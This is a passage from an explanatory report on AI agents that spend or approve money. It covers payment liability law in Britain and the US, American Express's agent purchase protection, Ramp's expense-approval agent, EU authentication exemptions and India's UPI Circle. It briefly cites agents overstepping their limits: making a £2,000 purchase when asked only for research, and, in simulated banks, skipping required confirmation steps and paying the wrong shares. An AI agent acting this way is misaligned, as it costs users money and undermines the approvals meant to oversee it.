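In Britain, the Payment Services Regulations 2017 treat a payment as authorised if the payer consented to it, or to a series of payments that includes it, in the way agreed with the bank or other payment firm. If the payer didn't consent, the firm must normally refund the money by the end of the next business day after it learns of the payment. The payer may have to bear up to £35 of the loss if someone used a lost or stolen card, and all of it if the payer was fraudulent or grossly negligent.

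The words about a series of payments seem to cover an open mandate, provided the bank has agreed to accept consent in that form. If so, a payment that breaks the mandate's conditions is unauthorised, and the payer has a good claim to a refund. But a payment that meets them is authorised even if the agent chose badly, so the holiday buyer would have no claim against the bank. The buyer would probably have no claim against the hotel either, because it supplied the room it promised. The law isn't settled, though, and The Payments Association says the same about an agent that makes a £2,000 purchase after its user asked only for research.

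British consumers, unlike companies, can also cancel most online purchases of goods within 14 days of receiving them, without giving a reason. They can therefore return many wrong purchases, such as shirts and shoes. The right doesn't cover flights or hotel rooms booked for particular dates, so it wouldn't apply to the holiday.

Companies also have weaker protection against unauthorised payments. If a business is larger than a micro-enterprise (one with fewer than ten staff and a small turnover or balance sheet), its contract with the bank can remove the £35 limit and the bank's burden of proving that a payment was authorised. The contract can also shorten the 13 months that customers normally have to report a problem. A company should read that contract before letting an agent pay from its account.

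US law depends on how the consumer pays. For debit cards and bank transfers, a consumer who gives someone else access to an account generally bears the loss if that person exceeds their authority, until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. If courts applied this rule to AI agents, the consumer would bear the loss even when the agent broke its instructions, which is harsher than the likely British result. For credit cards, the law limits a consumer's liability for unauthorised use to $50 and lets the consumer dispute charges for goods that they didn't accept or that the merchant didn't deliver as agreed.

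The debit card rule protects only consumers. A US company usually bears the loss on a bank transfer if the bank followed a commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith. An agent using the company's credentials would pass most of these procedures, so the company would have to recover the money from the payee or the agent's provider.

### The Treasury's questions

The British government recognises that these rules predate AI agents. HM Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026), open from 14 July to 6 October, asks how they should change. Question 15 covers authentication, consent, and liability for unauthorised payments. The consultation doesn't propose an answer or distinguish between an agent that exceeds its authority and one that uses it badly. New rules that dealt only with unauthorised payments would not help the holiday buyer.

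The Treasury also proposes giving firms that start payments for customers the right to lodge a mandate with a customer's bank for a series of payments. The bank would have to accept the mandate, which could make standing authority easier to use with bank payments. The proposal isn't specific to AI, but an agent's provider could use such a mandate to pay suppliers without asking the customer each time.

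The Payments Association expected the Treasury to respond in the last quarter of 2026, and the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator, to publish policy statements in 2027 or 2028. Companies that drop human approval before then will have to rely on current rules and their own contracts.

### Protection from card companies

American Express has gone further than the law requires. In April 2026 it announced Amex Agent Purchase Protection, which covers some purchasing errors made by agents. Tearsheet's *How American Express is underwriting AI agent error to unlock trust* gives the example of a user who asks for a quiet hotel room under $250 and gets one beside a busy street. The user authorised the payment and the hotel supplied the room, so the agent made a mistake of judgement, like the ones in the holiday example.

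American Express' *The next generation of commerce* sets out narrow conditions for the protection. The purchase must be made with a US credit card, by an agent that has registered with American Express and uses its software kit. American Express must also have received a statement of what the cardholder wanted, authenticated by the cardholder. A user who never said "quiet" would presumably have no claim, so users have a reason to give precise instructions. A company would need to check whether its own cards and purchases qualify. The protection doesn't cover invoices paid by bank transfer.

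OpenAI's wallet offers less protection. According to Wagman, its terms leave deliveries and returns to the merchant and preserve the card's existing dispute rights, which don't clearly cover an agent's poor choice.

Other card issuers would find it hard to offer similar protection today because they don't routinely learn what the user authorised. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo, which sets technical standards for card payments, is developing a way for merchants, issuers and card networks to see this information.

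### Who should pay?

People in the industry disagree about who should bear these losses. The Payments Association asked 100 finance and risk managers at UK online retailers who should pay when an agent told only to research options makes a £2,000 purchase.

| Who should pay | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| It depends on the circumstances and contracts | 24% |
| Several parties should share the loss | 21% |
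| The AI company | 18% |
| The payment firm | 15% |
| The consumer | 13% |
| The merchant | 9% |

The respondents all worked for merchants, which may explain why so few chose the merchant. Wagman expects the same bias when companies write the standards themselves, because each would prefer the loss to fall on someone else.

An enforcement attorney from New York argued at a banking conference in November 2026 that AI companies should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). This rule is clear for the shirt, which the user had told the agent not to buy, but less clear for the holiday. An agent that books the wrong weekend has exceeded its instructions if the user gave the date, but not if the user said only "a weekend in June".

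Ashfords argues against placing every loss on one side. Users would have little reason to trust agents if they bore the cost of everything a mandate technically allowed, and useful services might become uneconomic if providers bore the cost of every unexpected result. Ashfords would consider the quality of the permissions and safeguards and how each party behaved. That seems fair, but it would be expensive to work out for a purchase as small as a $60 shirt.

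Wagman suggests asking who could have prevented the loss most cheaply. For a flight booked on the wrong date, that would probably be the company whose model misread the request. For a vague request, it would be the user, and for a fare whose terms hid that checked bags weren't included, it would perhaps be the airline. Wagman cites the card industry's switch to chips as a precedent. The party that hadn't adopted the technology became liable for certain losses from counterfeit cards, which gave merchants and banks a strong reason to upgrade.

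But the chip rule worked partly because anyone could tell whether a shop had a chip reader. AP2 could make it just as easy to tell whether the merchant and the payment companies checked the mandate, so a rule that made a merchant liable for skipping the check would be simple to apply. There is no comparable test for whether an agent interpreted "near the beach" sensibly, so those disputes will probably remain slow, or the parties will settle them by contract or insurance.

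### How liability affects the decision to drop approval

Ashfords reports that the government's AI plan for financial services names uncertainty about liability, consent and fraud as a material barrier to adoption. Liability affects a single company's break-even rule, because a refund from the agent's provider lowers the loss per wrong payment.

Suppose 1 in 500 purchases by a company's agent is wrong, and each wrong purchase loses the company $4,000. A review that costs $3 per purchase and catches half of the wrong ones prevents an average loss of $4 per purchase, so it is worth keeping. If the agent's provider agrees to refund 40% of such losses, the review saves the company only $2.40 per purchase, which is less than it costs, so the company is better off dropping it.

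The refund clause may be worth less than it seems, since software contracts often cap the provider's liability at about a year's fees. If the cap is $6,000, the company collects $6,000 a year with or without the review, because even with the review, 40% of its $40,000 annual loss is $16,000. The review therefore saves the full $4 per purchase again, and the company should keep it. A company deciding whether to drop approval needs to look at the cap as well as the percentage.

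Keeping a careless approval step can also weaken the company's legal position. Suppose a mandate allows an instalment of $6,720 and the agent tries to pay $19,200. If no one is asked to approve the payment, the payment system should reject it, and if it doesn't, the company can argue that it never consented. If a tired manager approves the $19,200 on screen, the company has plainly authorised it. A manager who catches as few errors as Anthropic's testers did would authorise most of the agent's wrong payments. Human approval should therefore not override the mandate's limits. Anyone who wants to exceed them should have to sign a new mandate.

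Under AP2, a merchant that is unsure whether an order meets the user's needs can require the user to come back and confirm it. If merchants expect to bear the loss when an agent buys the wrong thing, many will routinely require confirmation, and staff at a company that has dropped its own approval step will still have to approve purchases at the merchants' request. Merchants have the least reason to ask when the order is for a named item from a listed merchant.

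## Ramp: an agent promoted from suggesting approvals to making them

Wallets, card limits and mandates control agents that spend money. The AI agent at Ramp, a US company that sells corporate cards and finance software, approves spending instead. Employees make the purchases, and the agent judges whether each expense meets their company's policy. It began by suggesting decisions to human reviewers and now makes many of them itself.

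Ramp was valued at $44 billion and had more than 7,000 enterprise customers, according to *Ramp raises $750 million, plans AI spending software* (Huspen, 2026).

### What the agent approves

Suppose a salesperson pays $140 for a client dinner. Traditionally, a manager looks at the receipt and decides whether the policy allows the expense. According to Ramp's *Policy Agent Overview*, the agent reads the written policy along with the receipt, the list of attendees, the trip details and the employee's role. It then makes a recommendation and cites the passage it relied on.

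If the salesperson used a company card, the restaurant already has its money, and a wrong approval means the company loses only the chance to ask for repayment. If the salesperson paid personally, approval releases money, but to a known employee whom the company can still ask to pay it back. Ramp chose this kind of task deliberately. Its *How To Build Agents Users Can Trust* (2025) recommends language models for work that is high in volume, too ambiguous for simple rules, and unlikely to go catastrophically wrong.

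The engineers began with an even safer task, handling expenses for coffee bought with colleagues, according to ZenML's *Agentic Workflow Automation for Financial Operations* (2026), a summary of a talk by Ramp. Early use showed them what information the agent lacked, such as employees' job titles, which it needed because some policies let only senior executives fly first class.

### Approve, reject or needs review

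The agent approves an expense that clearly fits the policy, rejects one that clearly conflicts with it, and marks anything else "needs review", with a reason. When an employee attached a golf receipt to the wrong transaction, the agent reported that it was unsure and explained the mismatch, which gave the reviewer something to check.

Sometimes an agent can't decide on an expense because the policy doesn't cover it. Ramp's *How 1,000+ teams automated expense reviews* gives the example of an employee's flight that includes a seat upgrade the policy doesn't mention. The agent passes the expense to a person. The head of accounting then adds a rule allowing upgrades under $200 for certain roles, so the agent can decide the next such case alone.

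This makes the policy a kind of program, and a badly worded sentence could cause hundreds of wrong approvals. A company should retest the agent after changing the policy. It should also tell its staff about the change, because editing the agent's copy doesn't update the version that employees see.

Ramp decided not to ask the agent for a numerical confidence score because it found that language models tend to give nearly the same score, 70–80%, every time. If so, a rule that sent expenses scoring below a cutoff to a person would send almost all of them at a cutoff of 85% and almost none at 65%.

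Ramp says the three categories are more accurate than scores, but gives no data. They are easier to act on, but they don't solve overconfidence, since an agent that is confident but wrong will answer "approve" and no person will see the expense. The company can find out how often this happens only by checking a sample of the approved expenses.

### From suggestions to automatic approval

Ramp describes three stages: the agent suggests decisions, then acts alone on some expenses, then has full autonomy. The agent's early users were very large companies, which received only suggestions. According to ZenML, some later asked for automatic approval of low-stakes expenses, such as those under $20, because the agent was mostly right about them.

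Ramp responded with settings it calls an "autonomy slider". At the strictest setting, a person reviews every expense above $50. At the loosest, which Ramp often uses itself, a person reviews only the expenses the agent finds suspect. Customers can also limit automatic approval to certain merchants or departments and add fixed rules, such as blocked vendors, that don't depend on the agent's judgement.

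The two ends of the slider protect against different mistakes. With the $50 limit, no single wrong approval can cost more than $50, however confident the agent is. If a person reviews only suspect items, a $3,000 personal purchase goes through when the agent doesn't flag it. A company can combine both checks, for instance by having a person review suspect items and everything above $500.

The suggestion stage is a good test only if reviewers decide independently. Ramp's *Use Policy Agent for approvals* describes a setup in which the agent assesses real expenses but only administrators see its recommendations to approve, so other reviewers can't simply accept them.

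However, hiding the recommendations doesn't turn off automatic approval. For new customers that keep Ramp's standard workflows, automatic approval may be on from the start, so a customer could skip the suggestion stage without noticing. This fits poorly with Ramp's own advice that each step should validate the one before. Ramp can draw on its experience with earlier customers, but a new customer has a different policy and different employees.

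Ramp doesn't set an error rate the agent must reach before promotion, or one that should lead to demotion. Customers move the slider when they feel comfortable. They can become comfortable simply because nobody has noticed a mistake, and relying on a thousand approved purchases has the same weakness.

### What the published figures show

In 2025, Ramp reported that the agent fully handled more than 65% of expense approvals within Ramp. It later reported a higher share for customers, saying that people now review only 10–15% of transactions. Ramp also says that customers' teams save four to five hours a week and catch seven times as much out-of-policy spending. More than 1,000 finance teams were using the agent less than six months after its launch.

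The 65% and the 10–15% measure how much of the work the agent does, but they don't measure the quality of its decisions. For example, an agent that approved everything would leave no transactions for people.

At $60 an hour, the four to five hours saved each week are worth $240 to $300. If a typical violation costs the company $30, that would cover eight to ten extra missed violations a week. Without knowing how many violations the agent misses, a customer can't tell whether the savings exceed the losses.

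If Ramp's claim about catching seven times as much compares real violations among the same expenses, the earlier reviewers caught at most a seventh of those violations by value, or about 14%. At launch, Ramp claimed the agent caught fifteen times as much as "non-AI alternatives", which would mean those alternatives caught less than 7%. Such low rates are possible, but Ramp doesn't explain how it made either comparison, and some of what the agent flagged may have been within policy.

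Ramp also claims at least 99% accuracy, again without a published method or a control group. The software review site G2 lists the agent's accuracy and policy compliance as "Not available" and labels the performance claims as vendor-reported. The research firm Forrester interviewed customers about Ramp's products but combined their experiences into one hypothetical company, so its results can't show how often the agent is wrong.

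Individual customers offer some support. Meng Murphy, a vice-president at the software company Glia, says the agent catches duplicate receipts and applies rules that cover only certain teams. Julia Braun of Highspot, another software company, says managers who used to face dozens or hundreds of transactions now review a handful. Ramp chose which customers to quote, and neither of these two says what the agent missed.

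### Why agreement with reviewers is a poor test

Ramp compared its automated approver with past human decisions and found that the human decisions were often wrong. Finance staff were lenient and approved expenses that seemed reasonable but broke the policy. ZenML adds that some reviewers didn't know the policy, some trusted their employees without checking, and some made lazy decisions, particularly at weekends. An agent trained to match these decisions would have learned to be lenient too.

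Agreement with human reviewers can be a very misleading measure of an agent's performance. Suppose 20 of 1,000 expenses break the policy, and human reviewers reject 6 of those 20 and approve everything else. The table compares three possible agents. The weak agent flags 4 good expenses and 4 violations, including 2 that the reviewers rejected. The strong agent flags 18 violations, including all 6 that the reviewers rejected.

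| Agent | Violations caught | Good expenses flagged | Agreement with reviewers | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 of 20 | 0 | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Weak | 4 of 20 | 4 | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| Strong | 18 of 20 | 0 | 98.8% | 99.8% |

Of the three agents, the one that approves everything agrees with the reviewers most often. The weak agent agrees with them 99% of the time but misses 80% of the violations. The strong agent agrees with them least often, because it gets 12 violations right that the reviewers got wrong.

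Overall accuracy isn't a much better measure. If 1 expense in 100 broke the policy, approving everything would be 99% accurate. A company needs to know what share of violations the agent catches and what share of compliant expenses it flags.

Ramp's solution was to build "golden datasets", sets of expenses for which its own team had carefully worked out the correct decision. Engineers, designers and product staff met every week to label expenses. They were also given up to 100 to label beforehand, which they didn't always finish. The automated tests started with five cases that the agent had to get right. As the sets grew, Ramp found that seemingly helpful changes, such as giving the agent more information, sometimes made its decisions worse. The engineers can also rerun the tests before switching to a new model.

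A test set must include enough violations to measure the catch rate, and factory inspectors have long had methods for calculating how many cases are needed. Someone also has to decide what counts as correct. A manager who approves a $78 dinner when the limit is $75, because the client's flight was late, has broken the rule but may have done what the company wants. If so, the company should write the exception into the policy instead of recording an error by the manager or the agent.

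Despite this lesson, the dashboard Ramp gives customers shows how often reviewers agree with the agent and how often they accept its recommendations to approve. A fall in either figure is worth investigating, but a high one may only mean that the reviewers are as lenient as the agent or accept whatever it recommends.

### Invoices: the agent still recommends

Ramp extended its agents to supplier invoices in October 2025, in an announcement titled *Ramp's AP just became autonomous*. The agents fill in accounting codes, look for fraud, recommend whether to approve an invoice, and pay some invoices by card.

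Ramp's agent has less autonomy over approvals than the title suggests. It only recommends whether to pay a bill, and Ramp says its AI review of invoices against a company's policy is still in beta. The agent can turn a draft into a bill without human help, but only if the policy checks pass, there is no sign of duplication or elevated fraud risk, and the agent has coded that supplier's recent bills accurately. The bill then goes through the customer's usual approval process.

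Finance chiefs also seem more willing to let AI suggest financial changes than make them. In a survey cited in PYMNTS's *FinTechs Hand AI Agents the Company Card* (2026), 52% would use autonomous AI to recommend changes to cash management or payment timing, but fewer than one in three would let it reallocate budgets.

Judging the agent separately on each supplier is a sensible way to choose the subset. But accurate coding shows only that the agent puts bills in the right accounting category, not that it would notice a forged bill in that supplier's name, and a fraudster would benefit from imitating a supplier with a long, clean record. When bills are created automatically, the approver may also be the first person to look at them.

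The evidence for the invoice agents has the same weakness as agreement with reviewers. Ramp reported that customers accepted 90% of 90,000 approval recommendations. If 1 invoice in 500 was wrong, there were about 180 wrong invoices, which can't explain most of the 9,000 recommendations that customers didn't accept. The acceptance rate would have barely changed if the agent had recommended paying all 180.

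Ramp also said its agents identified more than $1 million in fraud, over a period that Bramwell (2025), in *Ramp Launches Accounts Payable Agents*, gives as 90 days. According to a footnote in Ramp's announcement, the figure counts bills that the agent flagged as fraudulent and users later deleted, so some may have been duplicates or mistakes. Ramp puts the average invoice fraud for a mid-sized company at $280,000, which makes $1 million about four cases. Ramp doesn't say how many frauds the agents missed.

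Much of the protection comes from ordinary rules. According to Ramp's *Bill Pay approvals*, any change to the supplier, amount, payment date or bank account restarts approval, and customers can't turn this off. They can also stop employees from approving bills they created, and require a separate approval before the money leaves.

A company can drop approval for recurring bills without relying on an AI's judgement. The first bill in a series always needs approval. The person who sets up the series can then let later bills through automatically, but if the amount or payment method changes, the next bill goes back to an approver. If the rent is $8,000 a month, for example, a bill for any other amount would need approval.

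### Agent cards: the agent becomes the spender

With Ramp's agent cards, the agent makes the purchase. The cards were still in early access, according to Ramp's *Virtual cards for AI agents*. Ramp's *Agent Cards* describes a card number that works once, at one merchant, up to the amount requested, and expires after 12 hours if unused. The money comes from a fund with its own spending limit, and the card doesn't work for certain categories, including gambling, securities and pharmacies.

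These limits are tighter than a monthly card budget, but the agent requests the card. If it misreads a $60 price as $600 and requests that amount, the card allows $600, and only the fund's limit can stop the overpayment. The merchant restriction has the same gap. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) points out that if a company approves a renewal with a named supplier, a cheaper offer from another seller falls outside that approval, but if the agent requested a card locked to that other seller, the card would still work.

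According to Ramp's *Payments*, the agent confirms the merchant, the total and the source of funds before buying. A company should test whether a purchase fails if the agent skips this step, as agents sometimes did in Rupawalla's simulated banks. *Payments* also warns that card and fund controls may not apply to payments through x402, a protocol that lets software pay other software. Those payments come from a separate wallet, so the safest way to limit them is to keep little money in it.

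Agent cards also raise a separation-of-duties problem. Their purchases appear as regular card transactions, so the policy agent would presumably review them like any others. But the agent that makes a purchase also supplies the receipt and writes the memo explaining it, so one AI would be approving another's spending based partly on the spender's own explanation. Anthropic withholds this kind of evidence from its classifier for coding agents. A company can avoid the problem by sending all agent-card purchases to a person, or by checking them against an order that a person placed.

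### Which parts of the method suit supplier payments

Starting with small amounts works for invoices as well as expenses, provided the company also caps the total. The needs-review answer is useful when an order is missing, a contract is unclear or amounts don't match. But like any rule that relies on the agent's own uncertainty, it can miss a good forgery.

Correcting mistakes afterwards works much less well for supplier payments than for expenses. Reviewers can overturn the agent's decision on an expense and ask the employee to repay the money, but a fraudster who receives a supplier payment won't return it. A catch rate that is good enough for expenses may therefore be far too low for supplier payments.

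Suppose 1 expense in 50 breaks the policy and each violation costs $30, an average of $0.60 per expense. If the agent misses half the violations, the remaining loss averages $0.30 per expense, so a one-minute human review costing $1 isn't worth adding. In the earlier example of changed bank accounts, fraud costs an average of $100 per change. If the agent misses half the fraud, the remaining loss averages $50. A $10 phone call would prevent $45 of that, so the company should keep making the calls. In a survey cited by PYMNTS, 57% of finance chiefs already require two approvals or a callback for outgoing payments.

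There may also be no fraud during the suggestion stage, so the company has to put forged examples in a test set to learn whether the agent catches them.

Those test sets need a different standard of correctness from Ramp's. Ramp's reviewers define the right decision using only the information in its system, which is fair for checking whether a receipt fits a policy. With a forged invoice, everything in the system may look right, so the company has to label past invoices using what it learned later from phone calls, suppliers' complaints and bank investigations. An agent that fails on those cases may need better evidence, such as a record of whether someone has confirmed the new account by phone.

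## European payment law: waiving the customer's check while fraud stays low

Ramp lets its customers decide when to give the agent more freedom. European payment law bases a similar decision on a measured fraud rate. Banks and other payment providers must normally ask the customer to confirm each electronic payment. A provider with a low enough fraud rate can skip that check for some payments, but must bring it back if fraud stays too high. Lawmakers wrote this for payments made by people, not AI agents, but the rules show how an organisation can remove a human check in steps and restore it when the evidence changes.

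### What the customer confirms

The check, called strong customer authentication, is set out in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018). It requires the customer to supply at least two kinds of proof: something they know (such as a PIN), something they have (such as a phone), or something they are (such as a fingerprint). This produces a single-use code. For a remote payment, the provider must also show the customer the amount and the payee, and the code stops working if either changes.

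Like a wallet's approval prompt, the check stops most thieves even if the customer doesn't read the screen, but the customer has to read it to catch a wrong amount or payee.

For a batch of payments, the code has to match only the total and the list of payees. If software moved €500 from one listed payee to another, the code could still match. Some agents in Rupawalla's simulated banks paid out the right total in the wrong shares.

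The check is also weak against fraudsters who persuade the customer to pay. According to the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, such tricks accounted for 74% of the value of fraudulent credit transfers in 2024, up from 65% in 2023. The real customer confirms these payments after being deceived, much as an approver does with a convincing forged invoice.

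### Payments that can skip the check

| Exemption | What can go through without the check | When the customer must still authenticate |
|---|---|---|
| Low value | Online payments of up to €30 | When a running total or count reaches its limit |
| Trusted payee | Payments of any size to a payee on the customer's list | When adding a payee or changing the list |
| Recurring payment | Later payments of the same amount to the same payee | When starting or changing the series |
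| Transaction risk analysis | Online payments of up to €100, €250 or €500 | When the provider's fraud rate is too high or the payment looks risky |

For low-value payments, the provider applies a limit of either €100 in total or five payments since the customer last authenticated. The €100 limit covers only earlier payments, so after three payments of €30, a fourth still qualifies and brings the total to €120. A company that copies this rule should also count the payment it is deciding on toward the limit.

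The counter resets when the customer authenticates rather than on a calendar date. This avoids a weakness of monthly card limits, which can let an agent spend two months' allowances between reviews. But the customer only has to confirm the next payment, not review the earlier ones. A company could improve on this by letting an agent spend $1,000 and then holding further payments until someone has reviewed what it bought.

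The trusted-payee exemption has no maximum amount, so it depends heavily on the customer being careful when adding a payee. If a fraudster gets onto the customer's list of trusted payees, every later payment to that account can go through without the customer's check.

Another exemption covers companies that pay through dedicated systems closed to consumers, provided the authorities are satisfied that these systems are at least as secure. Providers use it more than any other exemption for remote credit transfers. If a company's accounting software sends payments to its bank this way, the bank may never apply its customer check. The company's own approval step could then be the only time a person looks at the payment.

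### Fraud rates and the payments they unlock

Transaction risk analysis is the only one of these exemptions that depends on the provider's fraud record. The provider's fraud rate must be at or below a reference rate, and the payment must be within the amount that the rate unlocks. The regulation's annex sets these limits:

| Largest payment that can skip the check | Maximum fraud rate for cards | Maximum fraud rate for credit transfers |
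|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

Even a provider with a low fraud rate must analyse each payment in real time. It can't use the exemption for that payment if it finds unusual spending or behaviour, unusual information about the customer's device, malware, a known pattern of fraud, an abnormal location for the customer or a high-risk location for the payee.

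At the maximum fraud rates allowed for cards, fraud costs an average of 13 cents on a €100 payment, 15 cents on a €250 payment and 5 cents on a €500 payment, if payments of that size are as risky as the provider's others. In the earlier wallet example, fifteen seconds of someone's time cost $0.25. At that price, asking the customer would cost more than it saved, unless dropping the check raised fraud a lot.

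The UK's copy of this part of the regulation, *Exemptions from strong customer authentication*, gives the full calculation:

fraud rate = value of unauthorised or fraudulent remote payments ÷ value of all remote payments of the same type

The provider calculates its fraud rate over a rolling 90 days. The totals for fraud and for all payments include authenticated and exempted payments, and fraud counts even if the provider later recovers the money. This is sensible because recovering the money doesn't show that the system was any better at preventing fraud. A company could likewise judge its agent on all payment errors, including those where it recovered the money, and use the loss after recoveries to decide whether a check is worth its cost.

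Providers cannot calculate a separate fraud rate for each band, according to the EBA's *Calculation of fraud rates in relation to Exemption Threshold Values (ETVs)*. A provider with a rate of 0.10% across all its remote card payments can exempt only those up to €100, even if it has hardly any fraud on payments between €100 and €250. Separate rates, which some in the industry had hoped for, would have made the higher bands easier to reach.

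A card payment involves two providers, the customer's and the merchant's. Only the provider that wants to use the exemption needs a low enough fraud rate, according to the EBA's *Criteria for the application of the transaction risk analysis (TRA) exemption*, but the customer's provider can always insist on authentication. A provider that skips authentication is also liable for unauthorised payments, so it has a reason to be careful. A company could copy this by charging an agent's losses to the department that asked for fewer approvals.

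Auditors must examine the provider's method, risk model and reported fraud rates at least once a year. They must be independent of the operations they examine, and they must come from outside the firm in the first year and at least every three years after that. The provider must also record its fraud at least quarterly, separately for authenticated payments and for each exemption.

### How a provider loses the exemption

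If the fraud rate goes above the reference rate, the provider must tell the authorities immediately and explain how it will bring the rate down. It can keep using the exemption unless the rate is above the reference rate for two consecutive quarters, in which case it must stop immediately. It can start again after one quarter at or below the reference rate, once it has notified the authorities and shown them the evidence.

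Suppose a provider handles €200 million of remote card payments each quarter and starts out qualified for the €100 band.

| Quarter | Fraud | Fraud rate | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | €240,000 | 0.12% | Nothing new. It can exempt payments up to €100 |
| Second | €280,000 | 0.14% | Report the breach and its plan, but it can keep the exemption |
| Third | €300,000 | 0.15% | Stop using the exemption |
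| Fourth | €250,000 | 0.125% | Notify the authorities and submit evidence before starting again |

After the third quarter, a customer making an €80 online purchase has to authenticate, unless another exemption applies. By then, fraud has been above the limit for about six months.

The provider loses only the band whose fraud limit it has exceeded. If a provider qualified for the €250 band and its fraud rate rose to 0.08% for two quarters, it would lose that band but could still exempt payments up to €100. A company can similarly move an agent back one stage without requiring approval for every payment again.

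Fraud may have fallen in the fourth quarter because customers were authenticating more payments, so it could rise again when the provider resumes the exemption. Similarly, human approvers can stop an agent's errors before payments go out, so a company judging the agent should count the errors in every payment it proposed, including those that approvers stopped.

### What happened to fraud

Fraud across the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) rose by 17% to €4.2 billion in 2024, but was still only about 0.002% of the value of payments. The rate was 0.033% for card payments overall and 0.091% for remote card payments. The average rate for remote card payments was therefore low enough only for the €100 band.

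Within the area, card payments without authentication had about twice the fraud rate of those with it. When the merchant's provider was outside the area, the fraud rate by value without authentication was three times the rate with it. These figures are consistent with authentication reducing card fraud, but the two groups of payments also differ in other ways.

For remote card payments, the rate also varied widely with the reason for skipping the check:

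| Reason for no authentication | Fraud as a share of value, second half of 2024 |
|---|---|
| Trusted payee | 0.02% |
| Secure company system | 0.02% |
| Transaction risk analysis | 0.08% |
| Low value | 0.11% |
| Charge started by the merchant | 0.12% |
| Recurring payment | 0.13% |
| Other | 0.16% |

Providers chose the payments in the third row because they looked safe, so their fraud rate is weak evidence of what would happen if providers skipped the check on every payment. Their fraud rate was only slightly lower than that of remote card payments in general. The general rate also includes payments to merchants outside Europe, where fraud is far more common, so the comparison overstates how much safer the exempted payments are. Perhaps the risk analysis picks safer payments, but skipping authentication adds back much of the fraud. The published figures can't separate the two effects.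 To do that, a provider would have to skip the check on a random selection of otherwise similar payments.

Selection has the opposite effect on credit transfers, where it can make authentication appear to cause fraud. Authenticated transfers had higher fraud rates than unauthenticated ones, which the EBA and ECB attribute to providers checking the larger and riskier transfers. Many of the exempted transfers were already unattractive to thieves because they were between a customer's own accounts or went through secure company systems. Transfers through company systems had a fraud rate of about 0.0001%.

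The safety of the trusted-payee exemption depends on the payment method. It was one of the safest exemptions for cards in 2024, but for credit transfers its fraud rate was about 0.004%, roughly four times the average for all credit transfers. A company's approved list of suppliers therefore may not make every payment to them safe.

Fraudsters also respond to the rules. The EBA (2025) says new kinds of fraud often target payments that qualify for an exemption. The average fraudulent card payment was €76, which the EBA and ECB think may partly reflect attempts to avoid authentication. A supplier might similarly keep invoices below a published review threshold.

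Some payments skip the customer's check for doubtful reasons. In 2024, providers reported 26% of unauthenticated remote card payments as falling outside the rules, nearly as many as the 29% they exempted through risk analysis. The EBA and ECB want to find out whether providers are applying the rules correctly. A company that relaxes human approval should likewise count the payments that staff classify as outside its policy, because a strict limit may achieve little if staff put too many payments outside it.

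### The rules are changing

The EU is replacing its payment laws, and the new regulation may change the reference rates. The compromise text in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) keeps strong customer authentication and requires the EBA to draft new standards within a year of the law taking effect. These will include how to calculate fraud rates and how to divide them between the customer's and the merchant's providers. Providers will not have to use the exemptions, which may depend on fraud risk, amount, recurrence, payment channel or whether the payer is a consumer.

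The text also relies more on software. The payer's provider would have to monitor each payment before sending it, and the payee's provider before releasing the money. If the payer's provider couldn't show the payer that both had done so, it would have to refund the payment, unless the payer had acted fraudulently. Companies could likewise demand evidence that automated checks took place when software replaces their own approvers.

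Another change could help companies with regular suppliers. The present exemption covers recurring payments only if they are all for the same amount. The new text would let a customer authenticate once for a series of credit transfers of varying amounts, if the supplier requests each payment under an agreement that specifies when and how the amounts can vary. Electricity bills could qualify. This resembles an open mandate, except that the customer's bank starts each payment and no agent makes any choices.

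None of this is law yet. The Council adopted its position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0, but Parliament still had to hold its second reading (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*). The chair of the responsible committee had said in May that she would recommend accepting the text without amendment.

Britain kept the EU's rules after leaving but handed them to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which reissued them as the FCA's *Technical standards on strong customer authentication* (2020). The government's legislation website still carries a copy of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), with a warning that it omits the FCA's amendments. The contactless limit in that copy no longer applies.

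Until March 2026, British shoppers could pay up to £100 by contactless card without a PIN, as long as their contactless payments since the last check hadn't exceeded either £300 in total or five in a row. The FCA's *Technical Standards (Strong Customer Authentication and Common and Secure Methods of Communication)* (2025) removed all three limits from 19 March. A provider can now skip the check on any contactless payment that it identifies as low-risk. When it proposed the change, the FCA expected most firms to keep the £100 limit at first, according to Linklaters' *FCA lays groundwork for scrapping contactless limit*.

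Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA statement on contactless limits* explains that providers must still refund customers for unauthorised payments, such as those made with a stolen card. Under the FCA's guidance, a significant rise in fraud could mean a provider is exempting payments that don't qualify, according to Lewis Silkin's *Contactless payments FCA updates payments services approach document* (2026). The FCA's approach gives firms more freedom than the EU's bands but sets no fraud rate at which they automatically lose it. Contactless cards are a fairly safe place to try this, since the fraud rate on exempted contactless payments rounds to 0.00% in the European data. A company with little experience of its AI agent has more need of a fixed fraud rate at which human approval resumes.

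Alongside the Treasury's review of payment law, the FCA is considering whether payments by AI agents need new rules, according to Payment Expert's *FCA eyes rule change as agentic AI comes to payments* (2026).

### India's fixed limits

India's UPI Circle gives account holders a simpler choice. The National Payments Corporation of India, which runs the instant payment system UPI, introduced it in August 2024 to let account holders share access with someone else, such as a relative or an employee. Under partial delegation, the other person starts each payment and the account holder approves it with a PIN. Under full delegation, the other person can pay without further approval, up to limits that were initially 5,000 rupees per payment and 15,000 rupees a month.

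An account holder could share access with up to five people, so full delegation exposed at most 75,000 rupees a month. That figure is easy to understand and doesn't depend on anyone measuring fraud. But a delegate with a perfect record gets no more freedom, and one who makes mistakes keeps the same limits unless the account holder steps in.

The National Payments Corporation of India designed UPI Circle's two settings for people, but they would suit an AI agent as well. In October 2025, it announced a pilot with OpenAI and the Indian payments company Razorpay that lets people buy through ChatGPT and pay by UPI.

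### What a company running agents can use

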